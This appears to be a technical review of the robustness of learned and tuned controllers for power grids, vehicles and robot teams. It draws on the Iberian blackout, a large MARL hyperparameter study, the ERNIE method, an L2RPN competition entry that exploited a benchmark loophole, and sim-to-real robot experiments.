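Reports disagree about why Baidu's robotaxis stopped. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report from April that draws on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, cites a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop on the spot and collect data. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) instead attributed the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform. It said the loss triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy, the action a driverless car takes when it cannot safely continue, and the cars stopped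 where they were. Baidu had not disclosed a cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed in outlying districts. China had meanwhile suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

Either cause would be a common-cause failure, because a single command or broken connection would have affected cars all over the city. Spare cars don't protect against that, because they run the same software and connect to the same platform. Stopping in place may be safe for one car on a quiet street, but on an elevated road with fast traffic it creates a new hazard, and a hundred cars stopping at once can overwhelm the people who have to move them.

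### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The most useful recent case for power grids is the blackout that cut electricity to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official presentation from the European association of transmission operators, sets out a tree of causes that includes no learned controller. The blackout is still relevant because voltage control failed, and the six inverters on the 33-bus feeder perform the same task on a much smaller scale.

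In the half hour before the collapse, the grid's voltage and power swung back and forth during two separate periods. Operators damped these oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Because voltage had dipped during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest by hand.

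The final sequence, which Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises from the full 472-page report, took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts and smaller ones by 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
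| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects and the system collapses |

Many renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced, whatever the voltage. If they absorbed 0.2 megavars per megawatt (an invented ratio), a 500-megawatt cut in output would remove 100 megavars of absorption just as the voltage was rising. An inverter under droop control would have absorbed more as the voltage rose, as long as it had capacity left and stayed connected.

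Each time a plant disconnected, the grid lost the reactive power absorption that plant was still providing, which pushed the voltage higher and helped trip the next plant. A learned voltage controller would have lost its actuators one after another, in the seconds when it needed them most. In the experiments on robots and vehicles, no actuator fault made the next one more likely.

The controller would also have had to act quickly. The 33-bus feeder's agents act every three minutes, but only 84 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the collapse. If the agents' schedule was unrelated to the disturbance, they would have had less than a 50% chance of acting before the collapse. A trained network can run far more often, but a policy trained on three-minute steps has learned nothing about what happens between them.

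Much of the information in a controller's training model would also have been wrong. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The margin was five kilovolts at best, and some plants disconnected even earlier because their protection settings were below the required level. A simulator built from the written rules would have overstated the margin. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and neither transmission nor distribution operators could see or control most of them.

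ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first on the continental European grid to involve a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting generators, so training a controller on earlier blackouts would have done little to prepare it. The grid's automatic defence plans mainly guard against a different problem, a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. They respond by disconnecting customers. The plans worked as designed that day but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

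The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends that generators respond to voltage wherever possible and that reactors switch automatically. ENTSO-E says it is already technically possible to deploy the proposed solutions. The blackout therefore strongly supports faster automatic voltage control, but it adds little to the case for learned control because conventional controllers can do both jobs.

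### Restarting the grid

Restoring power required different skills from preventing the blackout. Operators used two methods. One was a black start, in which a power station starts without outside electricity and supplies a small island, which then grows. The other was to import power from a neighbouring grid that was still running, in France or Morocco. Several islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to reconnect these areas from neighbouring zones. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the collapse.

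Power Magazine reports that power restoration was slow because some black-start units were hard to start, voice communication failed at distribution companies and power stations, and renewable plants that operators could not control made the islands unstable. The panel wants operators and major power stations to have at least 24 hours of communication that does not depend on public networks.

It also warns that energising lines with a lot of solar power too early can make a fragile island collapse. Inverters with learned policies could cause the same problem if they resumed normal operation as soon as their power returned. Their policies would have been trained on a large, stable grid, whereas in a small island one inverter's action moves the voltage much more. It would be safer for each agent to stay disconnected, or to use a simple fixed setting, until an operator readmits it. This rule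 would have to work without communication, for example by having agents wait if they receive no signal.

### What simulators can and cannot represent

The simulators used in most research on learned grid control leave out most of this. Grid2Op calculates only a steady-state power flow at each step, so it can simulate a series of line trips but not oscillations, a loss of synchronism or a voltage cascade that lasts seconds. Because a blackout normally ends the episode, the policy learns nothing about how to recover from one. Recent versions have an option, off by default, that lets an episode continue after some customers or generators are disconnected. With this option, Grid2Op can simulate partial blackouts, but still not the fast dynamics or a black start. The test in *FLARE* covers restoration, but only on a local feeder.

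Engineers have much more detailed simulations, which calculate how generators and voltages change from moment to moment. The panel used such simulations to test what might have changed the outcome. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost step with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators. A tester could use the same kind of simulation to put a learned controller through the 84 seconds. The test would be demanding, but passing it would be weak evidence that the controller could handle a disaster that unfolds differently.

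Even a detailed model depends on records that are often missing. According to Digital Substation, there were too few high-resolution monitors to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reported that the panel also had trouble obtaining data from companies in Spain, which limited its conclusions. The panel recommends that operators save a common model of the European grid immediately after any major event, so that later simulations start from the same state.

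Restoration is even harder to simulate, because it depends on whether a particular power station starts, whether staff can reach each other by phone and how many rooftop solar panels reconnect by themselves. The panel recommends realistic tests of black starts and island operation on the actual equipment every three years. Until a learned controller has taken part in such tests, its behaviour in a restarting grid will be largely unknown, even if it performs well in simulation.

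## Does tuning for performance in simulation also make a team robust?

Simulators leave out much of what happens in a disaster, but developers still rely on them to choose a policy. Part of choosing a policy is setting hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the neural network, before training. Developers usually try several values and keep whichever scores best in an undisturbed simulation. If the best-scoring team were also the most robust, they would not need to tune separately for robustness.

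Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that tuning a team for performance in simulation also makes it robust to mild perturbations, but this effect becomes unreliable as perturbations grow more severe.

### The 82,620 experiments

Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 simulated tasks, using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
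| Voltage control | 3 | Set the reactive power of 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters | About 200 |
| Drone swarms | 6 | Fly in formation, swap places, avoid obstacles | About 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3 | Time the signals on a grid of junctions, or keep vehicles in a line at a safe distance | About 1,000 |
| Robot hands | 6 | Push, stack, turn, throw and catch objects with two hands | About 80 |

For each task, they first trained a team with default settings and then changed one hyperparameter at a time. This gave 34 configurations, and they trained each from five random starting points. Every trained team went through 27 tests: one without any perturbation, 13 during a perturbation to measure robustness, and 13 after it to measure resilience. The total is

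5 starting points × 27 tests × 18 tasks × 34 configurations = 82,620

so an "experiment" is one test of a team, not a separate training run. By the same formula there were 3,060 trained teams, although the formula has no factor for the three algorithms. The study took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

Li and colleagues call all four environments "real-world", but they ran every test in a simulator. The drone and hand simulators model physical robots, and the voltage simulator uses real load and solar data. The traffic environment also includes a model of 28 junctions in Monaco, but they left that task out because its agents differ in what they observe and can do. They therefore tested traffic signals only on an artificial five-by-five grid.

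### How large the perturbations were

Six of the 13 perturbations falsify observations, six change actions and one alters the environment.

| Target | Versions | Applied to all agents | Applied to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, greedy attack, learned attack | Size 0.1 | Size 0.2 |
| Actions | Random, greedy attack, learned attack | 10% of the policy | 20% of the policy |
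| Environment | 50 random draws of the simulator's settings, with the worst result reported | Yes | No |

A greedy attack does as much damage as it can at the current step. When it targets observations, it picks the error that changes the policy's output most. When it targets actions, it picks the action the critic rates lowest or, if there is no rating, the action the policy is least likely to choose. A learned attack trains by trial and error and can plan for harm several steps ahead.

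The action tests blend an intended policy with a faulty one, as the Byzantine model does. Replacing 10% of every agent's policy produces an average of 0.6 wrong actions per step in a team of six inverters and 3.8 in a team of 38. Replacing 20% of one agent's policy produces 0.2 in either team. The two tests produce equal amounts of error only when there are two agents. Comparing "all agents" with "one agent" therefore also compares different total amounts of error, and the difference grows with team size. The paper's main text sets the learned attack on one agent at 20%, but an appendix describes a complete takeover, which is a far harsher test.

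The sizes of the observation errors are hard to interpret physically because the same value of 0.1 applies to voltages, joint angles and distances. If that value applies directly to voltage readings on the feeder, it is twice the permitted deviation of 0.05.

The environment test has a more serious problem because it changes the voltage limits used for scoring, as well as physical settings such as solar output, which varies by 30% in either direction. The lower limit's range, 0.65 to 1.25, overlaps most of the upper limit's range. If the test draws the two limits independently, the lower one is above the upper one about 41% of the time, and no voltage can satisfy both. Around 20 of the 50 draws would then be impossible to pass, and the reported worst result would probably come from one of them. In the drone tasks, the listed reward for a collision ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, so some draws seem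 to reward crashing.

### When good performance carries over

Suppose three teams score 70, 80 and 90 without perturbation. Mild sensor noise costs each of them a few points, and they score 66, 77 and 85. The order is the same, so a developer who picked the best undisturbed team also picked the most robust one. A severe attack then reduces the scores to 55, 30 and 40, and the weakest undisturbed team is now the best. (The numbers are invented.)

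For each perturbation, Li and colleagues calculated how strongly undisturbed performance correlated with robustness, then compared that correlation with the share of performance the perturbation destroyed. The more performance a perturbation destroyed, the weaker the correlation was. This relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

The example shows that part of the correlation under mild perturbations is almost automatic, because scores that barely change will correlate with the original scores. Badly trained teams probably strengthen the correlation too. The 34 configurations include learning rates ten times too high or too low for some tasks, and a team that never learned the task will do poorly with or without noise. For a developer choosing between several well-trained teams, performance in simulation would predict robustness less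 well than these correlations suggest.

Correlations were highest for changes to the environment, at above 0.88 for robustness and above 0.95 for resilience. This may be partly because some of those changes were to the scoring. A stricter voltage limit lowers every team's score without changing how the grid behaves, so it may leave the ranking of the teams mostly unchanged.

Action faults did not fit the pattern. The linear correlation for robustness was only 0.37, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues removed MADDPG, which had coped unusually well when a single agent misbehaved. Since they removed it after seeing the results, the higher figure is weaker evidence.

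### Robustness to one hazard but not another

Researchers have often tested teams against only one kind of fault at a time, which doesn't show whether a team that withstands one kind will also withstand others. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that existing attacks each target a single aspect, such as the observations, the actions or the reward.

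Li and colleagues correlated results across all 13 perturbations. Configurations that did well under one kind of observation error tended to do well under others, but performance under observation errors was a poorer guide to how they handled action faults or a changed environment. Results for all agents were also a poorer guide to results for one agent.

The paper calls these groups "uncorrelated" in its headings, but its statistical tests show only that correlations are lower between groups than within them. The tests may also overstate the evidence. The 12 observation and action perturbations make 66 different pairs, but the degrees of freedom reported for the comparison of one agent with all agents imply 144 values, the size of a full 12-by-12 table. If the test used the whole table, it counted every pair twice and included each perturbation's perfect correlation with itself. For robustness,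 the comparison of one agent with all agents was only narrowly significant, so it might not be significant after a correction. The evidence for a difference between observation, action and environment changes is stronger.

These correlations come from teams that had no robustness training, so they don't show whether training against one hazard protects a team from another. Li and colleagues give two earlier methods as examples of narrow robustness, but only one of the examples is well supported.

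The first is M3DDPG, which trains each agent to cope with small harmful changes in all its teammates' actions. Li, Guo and colleagues tested it in a StarCraft battle of four units against three, where an attacker controlled one of the four. The attacker's unit moved away and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face three opponents alone. Training with small changes to every teammate's actions had not prepared the team for one completely unreliable teammate.

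The second example is Li, Guo and colleagues' own method, EIR-MAPPO, in which agents estimate whether a teammate is faulty. The 2025 study cites it as robust to action faults but vulnerable to observation errors, but the 2023 paper reports that it stayed robust when one agent received false observations, which it had never met in training. According to the paper, a false observation does harm only by causing a wrong action, and the method already prepares agents for teammates who act wrongly. In the same tests, RMAAC, a method trained on observation errors, failed under action faults. RMAAC would have been a better example of narrow robustness, though all of these tests took place in games.

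Other results are also mixed. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic signals on random sensor noise. The signals handled random noise but did poorly when cars drove at different speeds. Yet M3DDPG, designed to withstand harmful actions, gave some protection against observation noise in simple navigation games, which surprised the researchers. Protection against one hazard sometimes carries over to another, but nobody can predict when, so a developer has to test each hazard in the requirement.

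The choice of algorithm matters in a similar way. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in overall robustness between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, but MADDPG coped better with action faults, and MAPPO and HAPPO with observation errors. They attribute MADDPG's advantage to its lasting exploration noise, which gets its agents used to teammates who act slightly wrongly. They attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to the central critic, but MADDPG has one too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

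### Seven settings and the reasons for them

In nine of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter affected performance more than switching algorithms. Seven of the settings led to general advice.

**Early stopping.** Developers normally keep the policy from the end of training. Li and colleagues found that robustness and resilience keep changing after undisturbed performance has levelled off. At each evaluation they added the scores for undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience, and kept the policy version with the highest total.

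Raising the critic's learning rate above the actor's improved all three measures. If the critic learns slowly, its estimates describe an earlier version of the policy, so the actor's updates are based on outdated estimates. Many software packages set the two rates equal.

**Leaky ReLU.** A neuron with the common ReLU function passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input is negative for all the training data, it stops learning. A false sensor reading can later push the input above zero, and the neuron then passes on a value that training never corrected. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number, such as 0.01, so the neuron keeps learning.

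**Generalised advantage estimation (GAE).** This technique, which MAPPO and HAPPO normally use, estimates how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. At each step it calculates

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V is the critic's estimate of future reward, and then adds up the present and later values of δ with shrinking weights. If rewards are hard to predict, V is often wrong and its errors pass into the sum. Li and colleagues think this is why teams did better without GAE.

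**PopArt** rescales the critic's targets during training so that changes in reward size do not disrupt learning. Turning it off helped, possibly because rewards in these tasks already had a stable size.

Agents with separate networks did better overall than agents that shared parameters. Sharing parameters helped in the traffic tasks, where agents have similar observations and aims, but inverters at different points on a feeder need different strategies.

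More exploration during training improved MAPPO and HAPPO, since varied actions expose the team to more situations, including some like those it may have to recover from. For MADDPG, the result depended on the task, because strong exploration noise that never stops can push a good policy into bad situations.

The advice on GAE, PopArt and sharing contradicts common practice, so Li and colleagues also tested MAPPO on standard benchmarks. The table shows average rewards (higher is better).

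| Task | Default | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three units | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| StarCraft, five units | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
| Simulated ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| Simulated cheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Turning off GAE cut the simulated cheetah's reward by two-thirds, while using separate networks raised its reward by almost half. In StarCraft, GAE made little difference and separate networks did worse. These results suggest that the advice depends on the task and would not suit every team.

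Settings that help individually may not help when combined. Li and colleagues fitted a regression to the best combinations, in which a higher weight means a setting contributed more to the combined result. Leaky ReLU (−0.24) and turning off GAE (−0.57) had negative weights, though both had helped on their own. The strongest exploration setting for MAPPO and HAPPO had a weight of 1.23 for robustness but −1.10 for undisturbed performance, so here a developer has to choose between them. Turning off PopArt (2.05) and using a faster critic (0.78) kept positive weights. The regression adds the effects of the settings together, so it cannot show which pairs conflict.

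The advice on discount factors differs for two of the environments most relevant to infrastructure. A lower discount factor, such as 0.9 or 0.95 instead of 0.99, helped in voltage control, which has short episodes, while a higher one worked better in the longer drone tasks. With a discount factor of 0.9 and three-minute steps, voltage agents give a reward one hour ahead 12% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 82% at 0.99. They may score well in half-day simulations and still neglect problems that develop slowly. Wang and colleagues' inverters used a discount factor of 0.99 and a shared network, so the new advice reverses both choices.

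### What the gains from retuning mean

Finally, Li and colleagues chose the best combination of settings for each task and compared it with the defaults.

| Change | Undisturbed performance | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 2.9% | 13.6% | 2.5% |
| Best settings for each task | 52.6% | 34.8% | 60.3% |
| The same settings, used with the robust method ERNIE | 89.4% | 65.8% | 83.0% |

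A 34.8% gain in robustness does not mean 34.8% fewer failures. For single settings, the study measures

change = (new reward − default reward) / (default reward − reward of an untrained team)

and the combined gains appear to use the same scale. Suppose an untrained team scores −100, the default team −20 and the retuned team −10. The gain is 10/80, or 12.5%. Now suppose a severe perturbation brings the default team down to −95 and the retuned team to −85. The gain is again ten points, but the formula makes it 10/5, or 200%. Small denominators like this may help explain why changing one setting altered robustness by as much as 1,123% on some task.

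Li and colleagues pulled the most extreme 5% of results towards the rest so that such values would not dominate the averages. This is reasonable for finding settings that usually help. But the rare configuration that fails badly matters most to a grid operator, and the adjusted averages understate how badly it failed.

The way they chose the settings also inflates the gains. For each task, they picked the combination with the highest total for undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience, then reported the improvement on those same three measures. The default settings were always among the options, so the total could hardly get worse. Chance adds to the apparent gain. If 20 equally good configurations each have a random error of about 5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 9 points better than it is.

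Early stopping has the same bias because it selects directly on robustness. That is a sensible way to choose a policy, but the reported 13.6% is not an independent test of it. Li and colleagues do not describe any perturbations that were kept out of the selection.

The defaults were also easy to beat because they came largely from software tuned for other benchmarks, with a small pilot study to adapt them. A developer who has already tuned a voltage controller should expect a smaller improvement.

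The averages also don't show how much power-grid control improved. If all 18 tasks count equally, the three voltage tasks carry a sixth of the weight and the six drone tasks a third. The average gain in robustness could be 34.8% even if the voltage tasks had gained nothing, as long as the other 15 tasks had gained an average of 41.7%. A separate figure for voltage control would still measure reward rather than the number of violations.

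### ERNIE: training for smooth responses

The test with ERNIE is a better check of the settings, because Li and colleagues had chosen them on ordinary teams before trying them on this method. Bukharin and colleagues designed ERNIE to stop a small change in an observation from causing a large change in the action. During training, it searches for the small error δ that changes the policy's output most and adds a penalty for that change:

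penalty = λ × max D(π(o + δ), π(o)), for all δ no larger than ε

where o is the true observation, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets how much smoothness counts against reward. The search and the policy can upset each other's learning. Each policy update therefore takes into account how the search will respond, which made training more stable.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that smoothness limits the damage from false observations. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, errors of size ε lower the expected total by at most

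2Lε / (1 − γ)²

where L is the most that the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 when readings are off by 0.01, L must be 0.05 or less. A policy that smooth would hardly react to its sensors at all. The proof explains why smoothness helps, but it gives little assurance for a controller that runs over many steps.

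In practice, ERNIE did better than the formula guarantees. Bukharin and colleagues trained controllers for four traffic signals, then changed the car speeds, traffic flow, road layout and sensor noise. ERNIE's reward was steadier than the ordinary method's under each change. When they trained each method from ten random starts, the best results were about the same, but ERNIE's worst were much better. That is useful for infrastructure, where an operator needs to know how bad an unlucky training run can be.

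Smoothness suits some controllers better than others. An inverter should normally respond to a slightly higher voltage with slightly more absorption, but a controller that switches power lines may need to act sharply when a load passes a limit, and a penalty on sudden changes could delay its response. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are not always smooth and suggest adjusting λ to the situation.

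Li and colleagues' settings raised ERNIE's robustness by 65.8% compared with its default settings. This shows how much tuning matters, not how much ERNIE adds to a well-tuned ordinary team. The larger gains may simply mean that the defaults suited ERNIE badly. The test also used the tasks for which Li and colleagues had chosen the settings, so it does not show that the settings would work on an unfamiliar grid.

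*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested ERNIE with its original code and reports that a newer method, WALL, won more often both with and without attacks. WALL trains against attacks that hit one agent and then the teammates that come to help it. It is unknown whether WALL would gain as much from retuning.

### How a developer can use the results

The seven settings are good first things to try for a developer of a voltage controller. A faster critic is the safest choice because it helped both alone and combined with other settings. Separate networks for the inverters are also worth testing. Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE need checking on the actual task, together with the other settings.

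Li and colleagues used an average of nearly 13,000 GPU hours per task, so most developers will have to test fewer configurations or fewer hazards. If they drop hazards, they should keep at least one observation error, one action fault and one change to the environment, and should apply the observation errors and action faults both to one agent and to the whole team.

Developers also need to keep the final test separate from the tuning. They could divide the simulated days and faults into three groups, train on the first, choose settings and stopping points on the second, and use the third only once, for the final test. For the 33-bus feeder, the third group might include an inverter stuck at a setting that appears in neither of the other groups. If the team fails and the developers retune it in response, the third group has become part of the tuning, and the next test needs new faults.

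## How can a controller come to depend on its simulator?

If training, tuning and testing all use the same simulator, a final test on unseen days and faults cannot reveal an error in that simulator. A controller can come to depend on such an error in several ways. The simulator may leave out something that matters, such as the delay before a motor responds, or it may contain an artificial rule that the controller can exploit. The software around the controller may also supply data in operation that differs from the data used in tuning.

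A controller can come to depend on its simulator even without machine learning. The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the 2026 L2RPN competition has no learned decision rule, but they tuned its thresholds, lists of actions and safeguards in Grid2Op. It came to rely on a rule that exists only in the benchmark, and it received out-of-date data on the competition's own computers.

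### A rule that cancelled attacks

The competition's 118-bus grid has 186 lines in three regions, and each scenario lasts a week. The simulated opponent can disconnect 22 of the lines. In each region, it schedules attacks about 32 hours apart, each lasting two hours on average. It is up to four times as likely to pick the most heavily loaded line as the least loaded one.

When an attack is due, the program cancels it if any attackable line in that region is out of service. It also leaves the countdown at zero, so at the next five-minute step it takes the next attack from the schedule and cancels that one too if the line is still out. A region has about five attacks scheduled per week, so the program could cancel all of them within half an hour because of a single line.

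Krame Kadurha and colleagues used this rule deliberately and say so. Unless some line is loaded above 95%, their controller disconnects one chosen line in each region and keeps it disconnected. They chose lines whose absence added little load to the others. There were 62 attacks over 764 simulated weeks, compared with 2,378 attacks when they switched off the deliberate disconnections.

The larger figure, about three attacks a week or one per region, is still low for this benchmark, probably because a related rule stayed active. After an attack, the controller often left the line out of service if it was the only one missing in its region, which blocked further attacks. Reconnecting lines promptly brings more attacks on this benchmark. A simple controller that always reconnected lines faced 3,513 attacks, although most of its runs ended early. It completed 92 of the 764 weeks, while a controller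 that did nothing completed 152.

Deliberately disconnecting a line prevents attacks in the benchmark, but on a real grid a storm can still take out another line in the same region. The disconnection also uses up the spare capacity that the N-1 criterion is meant to protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three identical lines carry 120 megawatts to a town and each can carry 100. With all three in service, each carries 40, and if a storm takes one out, the other two carry 60 each. With one line deliberately disconnected, the other two already carry 60 each, and if a storm takes out one of those, the last line has to carry 120 and overloads. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose another line could exploit this.

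The deliberate disconnections raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. The controller completed 60 weeks only with them and 33 only without them, so they may have caused some failures as well as preventing others. The controller opens these lines without first simulating the effect. Most of its performance does not depend on the disconnections. But nobody tested the controller with both the disconnections and the related reconnection rule switched off, so the 679 figure does not show how it would perform if it ignored the loophole.

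The competition score would not have revealed any of this. A tester needs to count how many faults actually occurred, as well as how often the controller survived.

### Network factors that went out of date

The controller also uses sensitivity factors, which estimate how power flows will shift after a change. They include the fractions engineers use in N-1 checks to see where a lost line's flow will go. These factors depend on which lines are in service, so the software must recalculate them whenever the network changes.

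That worked in the 764 local runs. On the competition platform, however, the code read the network's layout from a software object that the platform never updated, so the factors always described the grid as it was at the start of the week.

The three lines to the town show how this can mislead a controller. With all three in service, losing one moves half its flow to each of the others, so the factor is 0.5. With one line already disconnected, losing another moves its whole flow to the last line, so the factor should be 1. With the out-of-date factor of 0.5, the predicted flow is 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 90 megawatts, which is within the limit, but the true flow is 120 megawatts. The controller creates this kind of mismatch when it deliberately disconnects a line.

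The controller used the factors mainly to suggest actions and normally simulated each one, which limited the damage. Simulation can reject a bad suggestion, but it cannot recover a good action that the faulty factors never suggested. Krame Kadurha and colleagues do not report how much the error affected performance. Because of the error, their tests of individual components apply to a slightly different controller from the one the competition scored.

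A developer can catch this kind of error by recording the inputs on both systems for the same scenario and comparing them step by step. On a real grid, the developer could run the controller on live data without letting it act, and check every derived quantity against an independent calculation.

### Ten weeks that pointed the wrong way

The competition also let the controller retrain when new data arrived. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used this step to test one alternative set of lines to keep disconnected. With an hour set aside for the test, there was time for ten scenarios. The controller would switch to the alternative only if

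average gain > 1.96 × (standard deviation of the gains) / √10

In the validation phase, the alternative scored 16.5 points higher on the ten scenarios, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the controller adopted it. Across the 208 validation scenarios, the score rose by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance. In the final phase, the alternative scored 4.2 points lower on ten scenarios, so the controller kept the original lines.

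A few blackouts can produce swings of this size. If a completed week scores 75 and a failed one scores −50 (invented figures), completing one more of the ten weeks raises the average by 12.5 points. The threshold was also slightly too lenient, because it used 1.96, which suits large samples. The usual value for ten scenarios is 2.26.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also used the 208 validation scenarios to design the controller, running 33 evaluations of 14 versions to decide which mechanisms to keep. This could have made the validation result too optimistic, but the controller completed slightly more weeks in the final test on hidden scenarios, 189 of 208 compared with 184 in validation. However, its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39, and the team has not yet isolated the reasons.

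### Does learning do better than search and optimisation?

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in earlier versions of the controller. One suggested extra actions, but any improvement was too small to detect. A learned estimate of future results ranked actions about as well as the hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They also trained classifiers to predict which actions would keep the grid running long after a line loss. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the classifiers would pick the right one 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results cover only the models they tried.

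Learned controllers have scored very well elsewhere. *Learning to Run Power Networks*, published in August 2026, describes a controller inspired by AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Using only topology control, it kept the power on in a 14-bus grid for 98.43% of the available steps. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it averages the best point of each of four training runs.

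*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tests a learned controller on a 118-bus grid with attacks, from the same family of benchmarks as the 2026 competition. A neural network predicts how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each possible action. The controller keeps the 512 least risky actions, and a learned policy chooses among them. The paper compares this controller with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and with LJN, a specialised controller derived from the winning entry of 2023.

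| Controller | Grid | Attacks | Permitted controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | 118 buses | Yes, but mostly cancelled | Topology, generation, storage | Completed 91% of 208 weeks |
| *Learning to Run Power Networks* | 14 buses | None described | Topology | Survived 98.43% of steps |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 buses | Yes | Topology, one action at a time | Survived 22% of steps |
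| LJN, restricted version | 118 buses | Yes | Topology | Survived 36% of steps |
| PPO | 118 buses | Yes | Topology | Survived 6% of steps |

The 91% and the 98.43% are not comparable because the grids, permitted controls, threats and measures all differ. A controller that fails on the last day of a week-long scenario has survived most of the steps without completing the scenario, so the share of steps survived is always at least as high as the share of scenarios completed.

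Success on a 14-bus grid is also weak evidence of success on larger grids. Dogoulis and Cordy's method survived every step on their 14-bus grid, but only 435 of 2,017 steps on the 118-bus grid. The last three rows of the table can be compared with each other, though they rest on only five test weeks. In those rows, the learned controller lasted almost four times as long as PPO and decided 2.5 times as fast as LJN, but LJN lasted longest. LJN could also take several actions at once, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

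Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, a search with no learned guidance survived 7,220 steps on average, and a search guided by a learned policy and a hand-written estimate survived 7,250. The paper suggests that search and knowledge of physics may contribute more than the learned policy. Together with the 2026 competition results, this makes a reasonable case that learning has yet to show an advantage in quality over good search on these benchmarks, though it may be faster.

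Teams of learned agents have a weaker record. Marchesini (2026) introduces *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark for multi-agent control of power grids, and reports that current methods struggle on it. Fabrizio and colleagues' team of 20 line agents relied heavily on an existing expert program that finds actions by simulation. When they trained the team without the expert's demonstrations, it lasted an average of 1,985 steps in validation, compared with about 5,700 for their better version.

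A controller that searches still depends on a simulator, and needs it during operation as well as tuning. In the competition, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller could check its actions with the same kind of power-flow calculation and the same overload rules that then determined the outcome. A real grid's records of lines and loads contain errors, which would affect every check. Hoppe and colleagues' controller in Germany lost far more performance to errors in its grid model than to noisy meters.

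### Moving a robot team onto hardware

Nobody can measure the full gap for a transmission grid by letting an untested controller run one. With robots, researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on hardware and calculate the loss:

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

where J is the expected reward, or simply the success rate, of policy π. Labiosa and Hanna (2025), in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, provide the figures for a true team. Two humanoid robots shared one policy and one reward, and had to cooperate to score a goal, in some tests with a stationary defender in the way.

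Labiosa and Hanna trained the policy in a very simple simulator that represented robots as moving rectangles. The policy chose only where to walk and when to kick, while existing software handled vision, balance and movement. They then tested it in a detailed simulator and on the physical robots, from six starting arrangements. The table shows success rates averaged over the six arrangements, with 10 physical and 100 simulated runs of each.

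| Version of the training simulator | Detailed simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88% | 83% |
| Ball moves predictably after contact | 49% | 28% |
| Robots walk too fast | 61% | 62% |
| Robots have their true size | 58% | 52% |
| Kicks take a realistic time | 57% | Not tested |
| Noise added to observations | 52% | Not tested |

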